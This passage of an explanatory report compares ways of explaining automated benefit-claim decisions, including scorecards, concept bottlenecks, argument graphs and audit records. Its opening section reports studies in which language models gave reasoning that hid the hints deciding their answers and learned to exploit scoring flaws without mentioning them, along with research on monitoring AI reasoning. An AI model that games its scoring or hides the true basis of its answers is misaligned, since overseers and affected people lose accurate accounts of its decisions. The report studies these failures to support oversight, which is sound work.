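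*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long since replaced. In one version, they gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, because the models followed them to wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting such answers, and only one mentioned the cue. The others gave relevant-sounding reasons for the wrong answer.

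Companies train newer models to reason well and at much greater length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether two of these models mentioned hints that had changed their answers. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the file's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both rates are far higher than one in 426, though the tests differ. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so greater length did not indicate a more honest explanation.

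The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

These results show that written reasoning can leave out something decisive, though the rest of the text may still be useful. The hints may also make the models look worse than they would on real work, because a model can copy a suggested answer without any reasoning and so has no need to write about the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested cues that were harder to use. When the models had to work through a cue step by step before using it, their reasoning almost always showed them doing so.

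*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains why. A language model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce the next word. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text then serves as its working memory, so someone who reads it sees part of the actual computation. The paper recommends using this text to monitor AI systems, but warns that the method is imperfect and that changes in how companies train models could make the text less informative.

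In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning to try to detect particular kinds of behaviour, including cases where a change to the task had influenced the result. Monitors given the reasoning did much better than those given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally made detection easier.

Written reasoning is more likely to show what decided a case when the task is hard. Suppose the agency's model has to work out a claimant's entitlement from 40 payslips, with different rates and two gaps in employment. It probably cannot do this without writing down the subtotals, so an official who finds a wrong subtotal has probably found the cause of the error. Deciding that one bank payment looks like income is much easier. The model could do that before writing anything, and its paragraph about the payment might then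 have no effect on the refusal.

Monitors and claimants also need different things from the text. A monitor that catches a bad influence in most cases is valuable because the agency can then investigate the system. A claimant has only one case, and she needs to know whether the stated reason was the real one. The disagreement between Korbak and colleagues and sceptics such as Barez and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks, since written reasoning can be good evidence about how a model behaves without reliably explaining each decision.

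All these measurements come from models released by 2025, and the results varied widely between models and kinds of hint. An agency would have to run the hint test on its own model and its own claims, and repeat it after every update.

### Concept scores that carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck model can still have this problem, even though its last step can use only the named concepts. The record of that step can be misleading if a concept's score also carries other information, which is called leakage.

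Suppose the concept network gives each claim an income score between 0 and 1, and the agency puts that score straight into its scorecard. A claimant with enough contributions and confirmed residence then gets 3 + 1 − 5 × income, and needs 2 points. Two people submit equivalent bank statements but live in different postcodes:

| | Income score | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First postcode | 0.35 | 2.25 | Approve |
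| Second postcode | 0.45 | 1.75 | Refuse |

The record for the refused claim contains the right formula and the right numbers, but it does not show that the extra 0.10 came from the postcode, which is not among the concepts. A caseworker who reads the record would think that the system had slightly more doubt about this person's income.

Training can produce this without anyone intending it. If the agency trains both parts together, and past claims from the second postcode often failed, the network can reduce its errors by slightly raising the income score for everyone who lives there. If the agency instead trains the final part on the network's scores, that part can learn to use small differences in the scores as a signal. Training the final part on true concepts prevents it from learning such a code, but a postcode that affects the income score will still affect the total.

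Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score images of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then used the two scores to separate odd digits from even ones in images that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so knowing the correct answers could not help with this task. The predictions were still well above chance because the exact scores held other information about the digit's shape.

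The simplest fix is to round each score to yes or no before the final step. Both people in the example would then have no recorded income, and both would get 4 points. But rounding discards uncertainty, since it treats an income score of 0.45 the same as one of 0.05. The postcode could also still move a score from 0.49 to 0.51, changing a no to a yes.

The agency can test for leakage by taking claims where caseworkers have confirmed there was no income and checking whether the income scores still predict the postcode. If they do, the scores contain information that the label "income" does not cover. Checking whether caseworkers' corrections improve decisions would not be enough. Replacing an income score of 0.45 with 0 works because it removes the postcode's effect along with the doubt about income, but the postcode still affects people whose files nobody corrects.

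### Exact sums, unexplained numbers

In an argument graph, anyone can repeat the calculation that gave the claim a value of 0.40. No attribution method can match this, because the graph leaves nothing to estimate.

Even here, an argument can appear in the graph without affecting the result. Freedman and colleagues promise that changing the graph will measurably change the output. This usually holds under DF-QuAD, the rule they use, but not always. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the attackers combine to 1 − (1 − 1)(1 − v) = 1, whatever the strength v of the other attacker. A claimant could then refute the weaker argument without changing her score. An accurate letter would have to leave that argument out or add that it made no difference.

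The larger gap comes before the calculation. A language model wrote the argument that the payment looks like income and scored it 0.8, but the graph doesn't record why. The score may have depended on the size of the payment, the claimant's surname or the wording of the prompt. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people would also disagree about an argument's score, so they judged the scores by whether the system reached correct answers. That is a sensible test of usefulness, but it cannot show what produced a particular score.

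Hint tests would work here too, and the results would be easier to interpret than with free text. The agency could change the surname or add the supervisor's note, have the model score the same arguments again, and see whether the 0.8 score changes. If it does, the graph accurately shows what followed from the score, but the score depended on something that should not have affected it.

Glassbox, the design in which a Bayesian network makes the decision, has the same limit. The network's probabilities follow exactly from its tables and the evidence entered. But a language model supplies that evidence, and the network doesn't record why the model interpreted the file as it did.

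The record could also mislead in two other places. The first is the selection of variables, because Glassbox uses only the part of the network that seems relevant to a case. If the language model chose that part, it could misread the case and leave out the variable that would have exposed the mistake. Leonelli proposes including employment, income, residence and contributions in every benefit case, and dropping any other variable only after a check in the network shows that it makes no difference given the evidence. The second place is the letter, where a language model turns the result into prose. That prose is a post-hoc explanation, and it could stress the claimant's contributions when her income had decided the case. The agency can avoid this risk by filling in a fixed template from the network's results, or at least reduce it by sending the results with the letter.

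### How far into the pipeline each explanation reaches

The table compares the designs at the two main steps of the refusal.

| Design | Reading the bank statement | Getting from the facts to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque network with attributions | Not covered if the explainer starts from the extracted data | Approximate, and in need of testing |
| Scorecard or decision tree | Not covered | Exact |
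| Concept bottleneck with a readable final step | Opaque | Exact, but the concept scores may carry hidden information |
| Argument graph or Bayesian network | Opaque, because a language model supplies the arguments, scores or facts | Exact |
| Language model with written reasoning | Described in words that may omit the real reason | Described in words that may omit the real reason |

Embedded structures have a clear advantage in the right-hand column. If the claimant disputed how the agency weighed her contributions against her income, a scorecard or a graph would show her the actual weighting, while an attribution might not.

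But she disputes the label on the payment, which belongs in the left-hand column, and no design offers a guaranteed account of that step. Written reasoning at least gives her a reason she can check against her bank statement, such as "the same sender paid the same amount last month". The model may not have relied on that reason, though. To find out, with any design in the table, someone has to change the sender or the amount in the document, run the whole pipeline again and see whether the label changes.

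## What each design costs in accuracy, computing and labour

A scorecard or an argument graph gives an exact account of how the facts led to a decision, but it may get more decisions wrong. For an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions a year. The size of the loss depends mainly on whether the system works from a table of facts, images or free text.

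### Tables of data

The statistician David Hand found that simple models often reached more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites his earlier study to dispute the common assumption that complex models always predict better. The paper recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

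Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, which can help an agency choose among them. The comparison included no opaque models, so it cannot settle whether readability reduces accuracy. Explainable Boosting Machines and a method that searches for a short formula did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no decisions, such as benefit claims, Explainable Boosting Machines had a slight lead, but the results of most other methods overlapped. Nothing the researchers measured about a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best, so the agency would have to try several.

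Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, did test opaque models, including XGBoost, which adds up the results of many decision trees and is among the strongest methods for data in tables. They compared it with two traditional readable models, logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a single decision tree, and their own design, XNNTab. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and counts every category equally.

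| Dataset | XGBoost | Better of the two traditional models | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| Forest cover | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Gestures | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| Cars | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

XGBoost beat the better traditional model by an average of 6.1 points, but that average is a poor guide to any single dataset. The gap was 1.5 points for credit risk and 19 for gestures. An agency that relied on the average might reject a readable model that was almost as accurate as XGBoost, or adopt one that was much less accurate. The small gaps for credit risk and departing customers fit the argument that when outcomes are noisy, many models can do well, including simple ones. Accuracy also depends on which readable model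 is chosen. Logistic regression beat the tree on credit risk, but on cars it scored only 0.358 against the tree's 0.932.

If XNNTab counts as readable, XGBoost's lead over the best readable model shrinks to between zero and 6.4 points. But XNNTab is a neural network that adds up many narrow features, and a separate program searches for rules to describe them after training. One rule in the income data covers people who are unmarried, aged 37 or under and below a certain level of education. It accounts for 61 per cent of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and the other 39 per cent have no description. On the forest data, an average decision used 115 features. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete, so the traditional models are a better fit for an agency that wants something a caseworker can read.

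Additive models, which give each input its own curve, may be a better compromise. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a new one on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories, but these rankings do not show how far it was behind the best method. The paper also describes a smaller study in which Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with five opaque ones on 20 datasets and found the additive models' accuracy competitive. The new model also includes a term for every pair of inputs, because versions without pairs did less well. With 30 inputs, that means 30 curves and 435 surfaces, more than anyone would read.

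The additive model's smoothness may help when new cases differ from old ones, for instance if a recession brings claimants unlike any in the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut a region out of each dataset, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. The additive model lost less of its predictive power than LightGBM, an opaque method similar to XGBoost, on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, but two datasets accounted for more than 60 per cent of it, and the median was 0.12. All 22 tasks involved predicting quantities, so the result may not apply to decisions to approve or refuse claims.

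Miftachov and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the last step of their model, which predicts each case from a weighted average of past cases. On 55 datasets, the version with an opaque last step got 82.91 per cent of cases right, and the three readable versions got between 82.79 and 82.88 per cent. But two of the readable versions spread the weights so widely that each prediction effectively used about 29 per cent of all past cases. With 10,000 past claims, a caseworker would have to look at nearly 3,000. Limiting the system to five past cases, few enough for a caseworker to read, lowered accuracy to 81.28 per cent. With the same drop of 1.6 points, the agency would make about 1,600 more mistakes a year.

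### Images and text

Koh and colleagues' bird classifier was up to 6.8 percentage points less accurate when it decided from named concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses when it compared a concept bottleneck built on a widely used image network with a simple classifier that used the network's output directly. The paper also tried training the bottleneck to imitate the direct classifier's scores.

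| Task | Direct classifier | Concept bottleneck | Bottleneck trained to imitate the direct classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object | 91.30% | 82.27% | 85.47% |
| 365 kinds of scene | 47.33% | 33.64% | 35.44% |

The size of the gap depended heavily on the components. On the object task, using a different model to score the concepts reduced the gap to 1.2 points. Also using a stronger image network reduced it to 0.42 points, with 96.56 per cent for the direct classifier and 96.14 per cent for the bottleneck.

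High accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses its concepts. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in one common design with random strings of letters, and the model still identified more than 85 per cent of the objects correctly. In that design, each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers describing the image, and the final score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts the model can learn the weights it would have used without them, whatever the concepts are called. The researchers fixed this by adding a step between the sums that sets negative values to zero. Random words then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, as expected if the model uses the concepts' meanings. The researchers warn that their most accurate models still need testing for hidden information in the concept scores.

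*AnyBottle* (2026) reports a concept model that matched or beat its opaque counterpart on four of six image datasets and came within two points on the other two. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) compares several designs on four text classification datasets. A version of GPT-2 trained for the task got 92 to 99 per cent right, and an earlier concept-based method scored 1 to 16 points lower. The paper's own design was competitive with GPT-2 after an automatic step corrected its concept scores. Classifying short texts is much easier than open-ended writing, where Steerling-8B trailed most of its rivals.

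A benefit claim probably resembles Koh's knee x-rays more than the bird photographs. Using the doctors' own concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, and the law similarly specifies which facts decide a claim. A system that had all of those facts would be just as accurate without the rest of the file, so most of its errors would come from misreading the documents.

### Argument graphs and the opaque starting score

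An argument graph replaces a language model's final judgement with a formula, which may lose some of the model's information. Freedman and colleagues measured this on 500 medical claims, half of them true, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. Each graph contained three or seven arguments, including the claim itself.

| How the system decided | Share correct |
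|---|---|
| GPT-4o answered true or false | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o gave a confidence score, without arguments | 0.82 |
| Three arguments, with GPT-4o also scoring the claim | 0.83 |
| Seven arguments, with GPT-4o also scoring the claim | 0.80 |
| Three arguments, with the claim starting at a neutral 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Seven arguments, with the claim starting at a neutral 0.5 | 0.76 |

The smaller graph seems only two points less accurate than the direct answer, but much of its accuracy came from GPT-4o's own unexplained estimate of the claim. That confidence score alone was right 82 per cent of the time, and adding two arguments gained one point, or five claims out of 500. When the claim started from a neutral score instead, accuracy fell to 74 per cent. The arguments did carry some information, since guessing would have scored 50 per cent, but most of it added little to the model's estimate.

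The other results support the same conclusion. Starting from the model's estimate beat a neutral start in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. Adding two arguments to the estimate changed accuracy by only about 0.3 points on average, with individual results ranging from four points worse to four points better.

Starting a claim at a neutral score may produce more wrong decisions, but starting it at the model's own score can lead to a refusal that gives the claimant no argument to answer. Suppose the model scores her claim at 0.2, and the graph has one argument for the claim, with a strength of 0.3, and none against it. Under DF-QuAD, the claim's final score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the agency refuses it.

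Newer graphs depend less on the opaque estimate. In November 2026, Han and colleagues published a method that builds the graph from the positions of a debate's participants. It scores each argument separately from its link to the claim, and takes the claim's starting score from a second model that outputs probabilities instead of text. They tested it on 2,186 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case.

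| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model answering directly | 74.38% |
| Second model's estimate alone | 76.99% |
| Freedman and colleagues' method, neutral start | 65.69% |
| New method, neutral start | 74.75% |
| New method, starting from the second model's estimate | 78.41% |

With a neutral start, the new graph did about as well as the language model's direct answer, while GPT-4o's smaller graph had fallen 11 points short. The two graphs were tested on different tasks, and debates come with arguments already made, but benefit appeals do too. The opaque estimate still added 3.7 points, and the arguments added only 1.4 points to what the second model achieved alone. The arguments helped most when that model was unsure, but when it was at least 80 per cent confident, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. An agency could use the graph only for claims where the model is unsure,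 but people whose claims were refused with confidence would then get no arguments to dispute.

Han and colleagues checked facts against retrieved documents by using a graph to sort out conflicting evidence and then letting a language model give the answer. On one dataset this lowered accuracy from 84.42 to 81.00 per cent. Using the graph only when it rejected some of the evidence raised accuracy to 87.50 per cent. But because the language model makes the final decision, the graph is no longer an exact account of that decision.

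### Computing

A scorecard's explanation takes almost no computing or labour to produce, since the agency only has to print the points. Explaining an opaque model requires running it again, often many times.

Computing the exact Shapley values behind SHAP requires a score for every possible set of inputs, so n inputs need 2ⁿ scores. The benefit example needed only eight, but 20 inputs need 1,048,576 and 47 need about 141 trillion. Each score may also be an average over many past claims, which multiplies the computation.

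Software therefore usually tries only a random sample of the possible orders for filling in the inputs, starting each time from a randomly chosen past claim. With 20 inputs, one order takes 21 runs, so 1,000 orders take 21,000 runs. Averaging over more orders makes the result more stable, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm can calculate exact values without going through the sets one by one. Where a tree splits on an input that is present, the algorithm follows the claimant's branch. If the input is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training claims went each way. It handles all the sets together by tracking how many sets of each size reach each endpoint. The work grows with the total number of endpoints and the square of the tree's depth. For 500 trees with 64 endpoints each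 and a depth of six, that is about 500 × 64 × 6² = 1.15 million small steps, which a computer can finish in well under a second. The values are exact only for this way of filling in missing inputs.

No comparable shortcut works for every kind of model. Garouani and colleagues cite a proof that computing exact values is NP-hard for some neural networks and even for logistic regression, so no known fast method always works. They add that many organisations have struggled to produce explanations quickly enough for users. The agency can avoid the problem with logistic regression by reading the weights directly.

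Sampling is practical when the model is a small network that runs in a fraction of a millisecond. It would be far too expensive if a language model decided each claim. At one cent per call, 21,000 calls would cost €210 for one refusal letter. Checking a single counterfactual would cost one more cent.

Argument graphs also need extra calls, but far fewer. In Freedman and colleagues' method, a graph with seven arguments takes 13 calls: six to write the arguments below the claim, six to score them and one to score the claim. Giving the claim a neutral starting score saves the last call. The three-argument graph takes five calls, and the largest graph in the later prototype, with 73 arguments, would take 145.

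The number of calls can overstate the computing and time needed. Freedman and colleagues limited each argument to 128 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, so six arguments could contain at most 768. They gave the model the same limit when it reasoned step by step in a single text. Many calls can also run at the same time. But if every call includes the claimant's file, the model processes her documents 13 times. Larger graphs also don't always improve accuracy much. GPT-4o's larger graph was less accurate than the smaller one unless the claim started from neutral, and Han and colleagues' deeper graphs gained 0.09 points with three times as many arguments as their shallow ones. Building the graphs once from the regulations, as ArgEval does, avoids most of the repeated processing.

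Readable models can take longer to train. In Billa and colleagues' tests, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long as the ordinary method. Its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. The researchers limited each final training run to 300 seconds on one processor core, so the extra time matters little to an agency that retrains its model once a year.

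### Labour

Staff time is often a larger expense. Koh and colleagues' x-ray model used 363,690 concept labels, and the bird model used about 1.3 million. If the agency wanted five facts labelled in each of 10,000 old claims, and a caseworker needed half a minute per fact, the labelling would take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

Newer image systems avoid most of this work. A language model suggests concepts based on the category names, and another model scores how well each concept fits an image. That may be good enough for recognising flowers, but whether a payment counts as income is a legal question, so someone who knows the rules would still have to check a sample of the labels. The agency could also reuse the findings in its old files, but would then train the model on any mistakes its caseworkers had made.

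A Bayesian network needs fewer examples but more expert judgement. In Leonelli's benefits network, eligibility depends on four variables. If all of them are yes-or-no, experts have to give a probability of eligibility for each of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations. They also have to give one probability each for employment, residence and contributions, and two for income, which depends on employment. A small group could settle all 21 in an afternoon. If eligibility depended on ten variables, it alone would require 1,024 probabilities. Experts can avoid most of them by writing a rule, such as refusing everyone who lives abroad, but they have to agree on the rule and revise it when the law changes.

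An agency that uses an opaque model avoids this work at the start, but it has to maintain a separate explainer for as long as it uses one. Developers have to choose how the explainer fills in missing inputs, check how much its results vary and retest it whenever the model changes. Garouani and colleagues note that these tools often need settings that non-experts cannot easily choose, and that there is no standard measure for judging which tool is better. Even when an explanation reveals a fault, developers usually cannot tell from it how to correct the model.

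Apart from keeping records, which every design requires, the main costs fall as follows:

| Cost | Who pays | When | Per system or per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy, where a readable design has it | Claimants wrongly refused, and taxpayers when the agency wrongly approves a claim | Throughout use | Per decision |
| Training and comparing readable models | The agency's developers | Before launch and at each retraining | Per system |
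| Labelling concepts | Caseworkers or hired labellers | Before launch and when the concepts change | Per system |
| Building a Bayesian network | Legal and subject experts | Before launch and when the law changes | Per system |
| Testing and maintaining a separate explainer | The agency's developers | Before launch and after each model update | Per system |
| Computing attributions or counterfactuals | The agency | After each decision it explains | Per decision |
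| Writing and scoring a new argument graph | The agency | Before each decision | Per decision |

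## Reconstructing a decision later

All of these designs need records, because people usually check a decision long after the system made it. Suppose the agency refuses the claim on 10 June, replaces its model in September and hears the claimant's appeal in November. The official handling the appeal has to find out what the system did in June.

### The refusal from design to retirement

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) lists records worth keeping from the moment an organisation decides to buy or build a system. At the design stage, the agency should write down what the system is for, how it defines income, why it set the threshold at 0.5, which alternatives it rejected and who approved these choices. If it buys the system, the contract should let it inspect the vendor's records. None of the designs provides this information by itself. A scorecard shows that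 it subtracts five points for recorded income, but not who decided that a bank transfer could count as income.

When the agency trains a model, it should keep a fixed copy of the past claims it used, their labels, the code and settings, the test results and the finished model. It should also store a hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. Recording the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training, helps the agency repeat the run. Keeping the finished network is safer than relying on the seed, because different hardware or software can produce a different network from the same seed. The agency also needs software that can still run the network, whereas a scorecard fits on one page. If the agency rents a language model from a vendor, it may be able to record only the model's name and version.

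When the system goes live, the agency needs a dated entry for every part of the pipeline: the model, the threshold, the program that reads bank statements, any prompts, and the explainer with its settings and reference claims. It should also keep the instructions it gives caseworkers. Cobbe and her co-authors warn that these instructions cannot replace a record of what people did, because daily practice often departs from them.

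On 10 June, the agency should save the bank statement as it arrived, the label "income", the score of 0.40 and the letter. It should also save what the caseworker saw on her screen, how long she had the file open and whether she changed anything. The designs differ most at this stage:

| Design | What it produces while deciding | What else the agency has to save |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | The score | The network, and any explanation with the explainer's version, settings, seed and reference claims |
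| Scorecard or decision tree | The points or the path | The version in force |
| Concept bottleneck model | The concept scores and the final sum | Both parts of the model, and any correction by a caseworker |
| Argument graph | The arguments, their scores and the calculation | The prompts, the language model's version and settings, and the rule for combining scores |
| Bayesian network | The values entered, the checks and the probabilities | The probability tables in force, the prompts and the language model's version |
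| Language model with written reasoning | The reasoning and the answer | The prompts, the model's version, its settings and the seed |

If an agency decides a claim in June, an official can retrace a decision tree's path in November from the tree and the claimant's data. But a language model might write different arguments the next time, so the agency has to save an argument graph in June or risk losing it. The same is true of written reasoning, which may leave out what decided the claim even if the agency saves it.

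When the agency replaces the model in September, it should archive the old one with the dates it was in use, the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. Nobody can rerun the June decision if the old model was an opaque network and the agency has overwritten it. With an overwritten scorecard, someone can still check the addition by hand if the agency kept the claimant's points.

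On appeal, the official can change the payment's label to "loan repayment" and run the June version again. The record of the appeal should include the new evidence, the result and whether anyone looked for other claims with the same mistake.

After retiring the system, the agency still needs the old models and the software that runs them for as long as people can challenge decisions. Keeping the claims is harder to justify. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, a 2020 paper on the costs and benefits of explanations, warns that storing a log for every decision is expensive and can conflict with privacy laws, which generally require organisations to delete personal data soon after using them. The agency could delete the claims on a fixed date after the last possible appeal and keep only anonymous test cases.

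### Explanations produced only on appeal

An agency with an opaque network could save money by explaining a refusal only if someone appeals, but by then the network, the reference claims or the explainer may have changed. The first row below gives the claimant's attributions as the agency would have calculated them in June. The other two rows are invented examples of what it might calculate in November.

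| Network and reference claims used | Starting value | Contributions | Payment | Residence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from June | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.35 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| June network, November claims | 0.50 | +0.15 | −0.30 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| Both from November | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.10 | +0.07 | 0.47 |

In the second row, the network is the same and the score is still 0.40, but a recession has brought in claimants with shorter work histories. Compared with them, her 18 months of contributions look better. The calculation is correct, but it compares her with people who had not yet applied when the agency refused her claim. The third row is worse because it explains a decision the agency never made. A claimant who relied on it might spend her appeal defending her contributions, even though they had helped her in June.

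The agency can avoid this by producing the explanation in June and storing it with the explainer's version and settings, the random seed, and hashes of the network and the reference claims. This also stops the agency from trying several settings in November and choosing the explanation that best defends the refusal.

If a language model makes the decisions, explaining the decision on every claim in June may cost too much. The agency might instead archive everything it needs to produce the explanation later. That works only if the agency controls the model, because a vendor could withdraw it before the appeal.

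A stored explanation can still be inaccurate, for example if LIME picked the wrong input in June. The claimant may also ask a question that nobody anticipated, such as whether the system would have approved her claim if it had ignored the payment. The agency has to run the June model to answer that, so it should keep the model even if it has stored an explanation.

### What an exact record leaves out

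A scorecard's record has none of these problems, but it doesn't explain why the scorecard's rules were chosen. Suppose an algorithm set the deduction for income at five points because caseworkers had refused many past claimants who received transfers from relatives. The record of a new refusal would show the five-point deduction but not the past decisions that led to it. MYCIN's replayed rules also left out the reasons behind them.

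An argument graph may lack a record of how a single number was produced, such as the 0.8 for the payment argument. To test what influenced that number, an official would need the exact prompt, the documents the language model read and the version of the model.

Saving the options that the system rejected also helps. If the program that read the bank statement gave "income" a score of 0.52 and "loan repayment" 0.46, but saved only the winning label, the official would never learn how close the choice had been. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, tests the value of such records with six questions an auditor might ask. The auditor could answer all six from the system's records, which include the alternatives, but only two from an ordinary log of approvals and refusals. The system's designers wrote the questions, two of which concern alternatives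 that an ordinary log never contains. The test is therefore better evidence for saving alternatives than for using this system.

### Explanations as evidence about a system

Stored explanations can also show how a whole system changes over time. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes using them in the safety files that England's health service already requires for medical software. Gigiu is an independent researcher, and the proposal is not NHS policy.

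It adds explanations at five points: when developers identify hazards, when they validate the system, when clinicians evaluate it, when someone approves its release, and while it is in use. Developers would link each explanation to hashes of the model or data, so a later reviewer could tell which version the explanation describes.

Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. SHAP shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and gives too little weight to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The team records this as a hazard, retrains the model and checks the explanations again. After release, the team watches for changes in which inputs matter most. Nobody has tried the framework in a working hospital. Gigiu accepts that SHAP and LIME can be unstable, and would use them only to support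 other safety tests.

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, published in October, tries to measure whether a system is becoming harder to explain. Pathak calls the decisions that an organisation cannot explain well enough its "explainability debt", and gives each explanation a quality score made up of three parts:

- **50 per cent:** how much of the variation in predictions SHAP's top eight inputs cover.
- **30 per cent:** how well SHAP and LIME agree about which inputs matter.
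- **20 per cent:** how similar the explanation is to the previous week's explanations for similar decisions.

The debt score is the share of decisions whose best available explanation falls below a chosen quality threshold. Pathak tested the score on one fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day, sampling 500 decisions each week and using a threshold of 0.75. Over a year, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.23, while the system's accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent. Pathak attributes most of the rise to a change in how often customers made payments.

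The case study's figures are precise but inconsistent, which makes it less convincing. Halfway through the year, a straight line through the scores predicted that the debt would pass the limit of 0.25 in week 50. Pathak says it did so in week 52, but the score reported for that week is 0.23. Pathak also attributes 78 per cent of the debt to large transactions, which made up 12 per cent of all transactions. Even if the system had failed to explain every one of them, they would account for only about half of a score of 0.23. Large transactions were overrepresented in the weekly samples, but allowing for that does not make the figures fit.

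A low debt score does not establish that the explanations are faithful to the model, because SHAP and LIME can agree on the same mistake. It also does not show whether the organisation could reconstruct an old decision.

An agency could test whether its decisions can be reconstructed by picking 50 old refusals each month and trying to reproduce them from the records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, recommends a similar audit, in which the auditor reports how often reruns match the original decisions and investigates the mismatches. If 46 of the 50 refusals came out the same, the agency would investigate the other four, ideally before those claimants appealed.

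### Finding the mistake in an AI agent's run

An AI agent can make a mistake at any of dozens of steps. In the benefit case, an agent might read the bank statement, look up the sender, check the regulations and enter a refusal. If the agent looked up the wrong person at the second step, an attribution for the final decision would not show that error.

The experiments by Chaduvula and colleagues support using the execution trace to reconstruct a decision, though less strongly than their headline figures suggest. They first trained two models to tell advertisements for IT jobs from others, and measured how much the ranking of important words changed when they slightly altered the text. The ranking was more stable for logistic regression, whose weights people can read without an explainer, than for a small neural network, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.61.

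They then studied agents on 50 airline customer service tasks and 33 web research tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, checked each trace for six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the current state. It was not told whether the agent had succeeded.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 found state-tracking errors in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones, hence the figure of 2.7 times. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. On the web tasks, state-tracking errors were slightly less common in failed runs than in successful ones, but only two runs succeeded, so the comparison means little. Choosing the wrong tool was the more distinctive problem there, appearing in 48 per cent of failures and in neither success.

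To test attributions, the researchers trained a simple model to predict success on the airline tasks from GPT-5's six yes-or-no findings, then applied SHAP to that model. SHAP could rank the kinds of problem, but it had no information about individual steps, so it could not have located a mistake. Attributions for single steps might do better. The researchers did not compare GPT-5's findings with human judgements, so some of the errors it reported may not have been errors.

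Vineis and colleagues included people in their September 2026 evaluation. For each thing the agent has to establish, their method looks for support separately in the agent's own notes and in outside evidence. If the file contained a letter from the claimant's sister about the loan, and the agent proceeded as if it had no evidence of a loan, the method should report that the agent missed outside evidence. But if the agent had written "this looks like wages" in its notes, the method could count that as internal support.

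The method was applied to 548 traces of agents answering questions. For 32 of these, a person built a reference account directly from the trace. The method's structured reports matched 82 per cent of the entries in these accounts, compared with 6 per cent when a language model filled in the same form from a single prompt. An entry was marked wrong if any detail in it was wrong.

The evaluation also shows why an agency should not paste a trace straight into a language model and ask for a summary. Human raters found 73 per cent of such summaries sufficiently complete, but judged 46 per cent unfaithful to the trace. They rated 31 per cent of these summaries as good overall, compared with 97 per cent of those based on the structured reports.

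The method can explain only what the agent's software logged. It scored 90 and 84 per cent on the two sets of traces that included tool calls, but 64 per cent on a third set that contained mostly the agent's internal reasoning. The missing tool calls may explain the difference, though the sets differed in other ways too.

### Rerunning an agent

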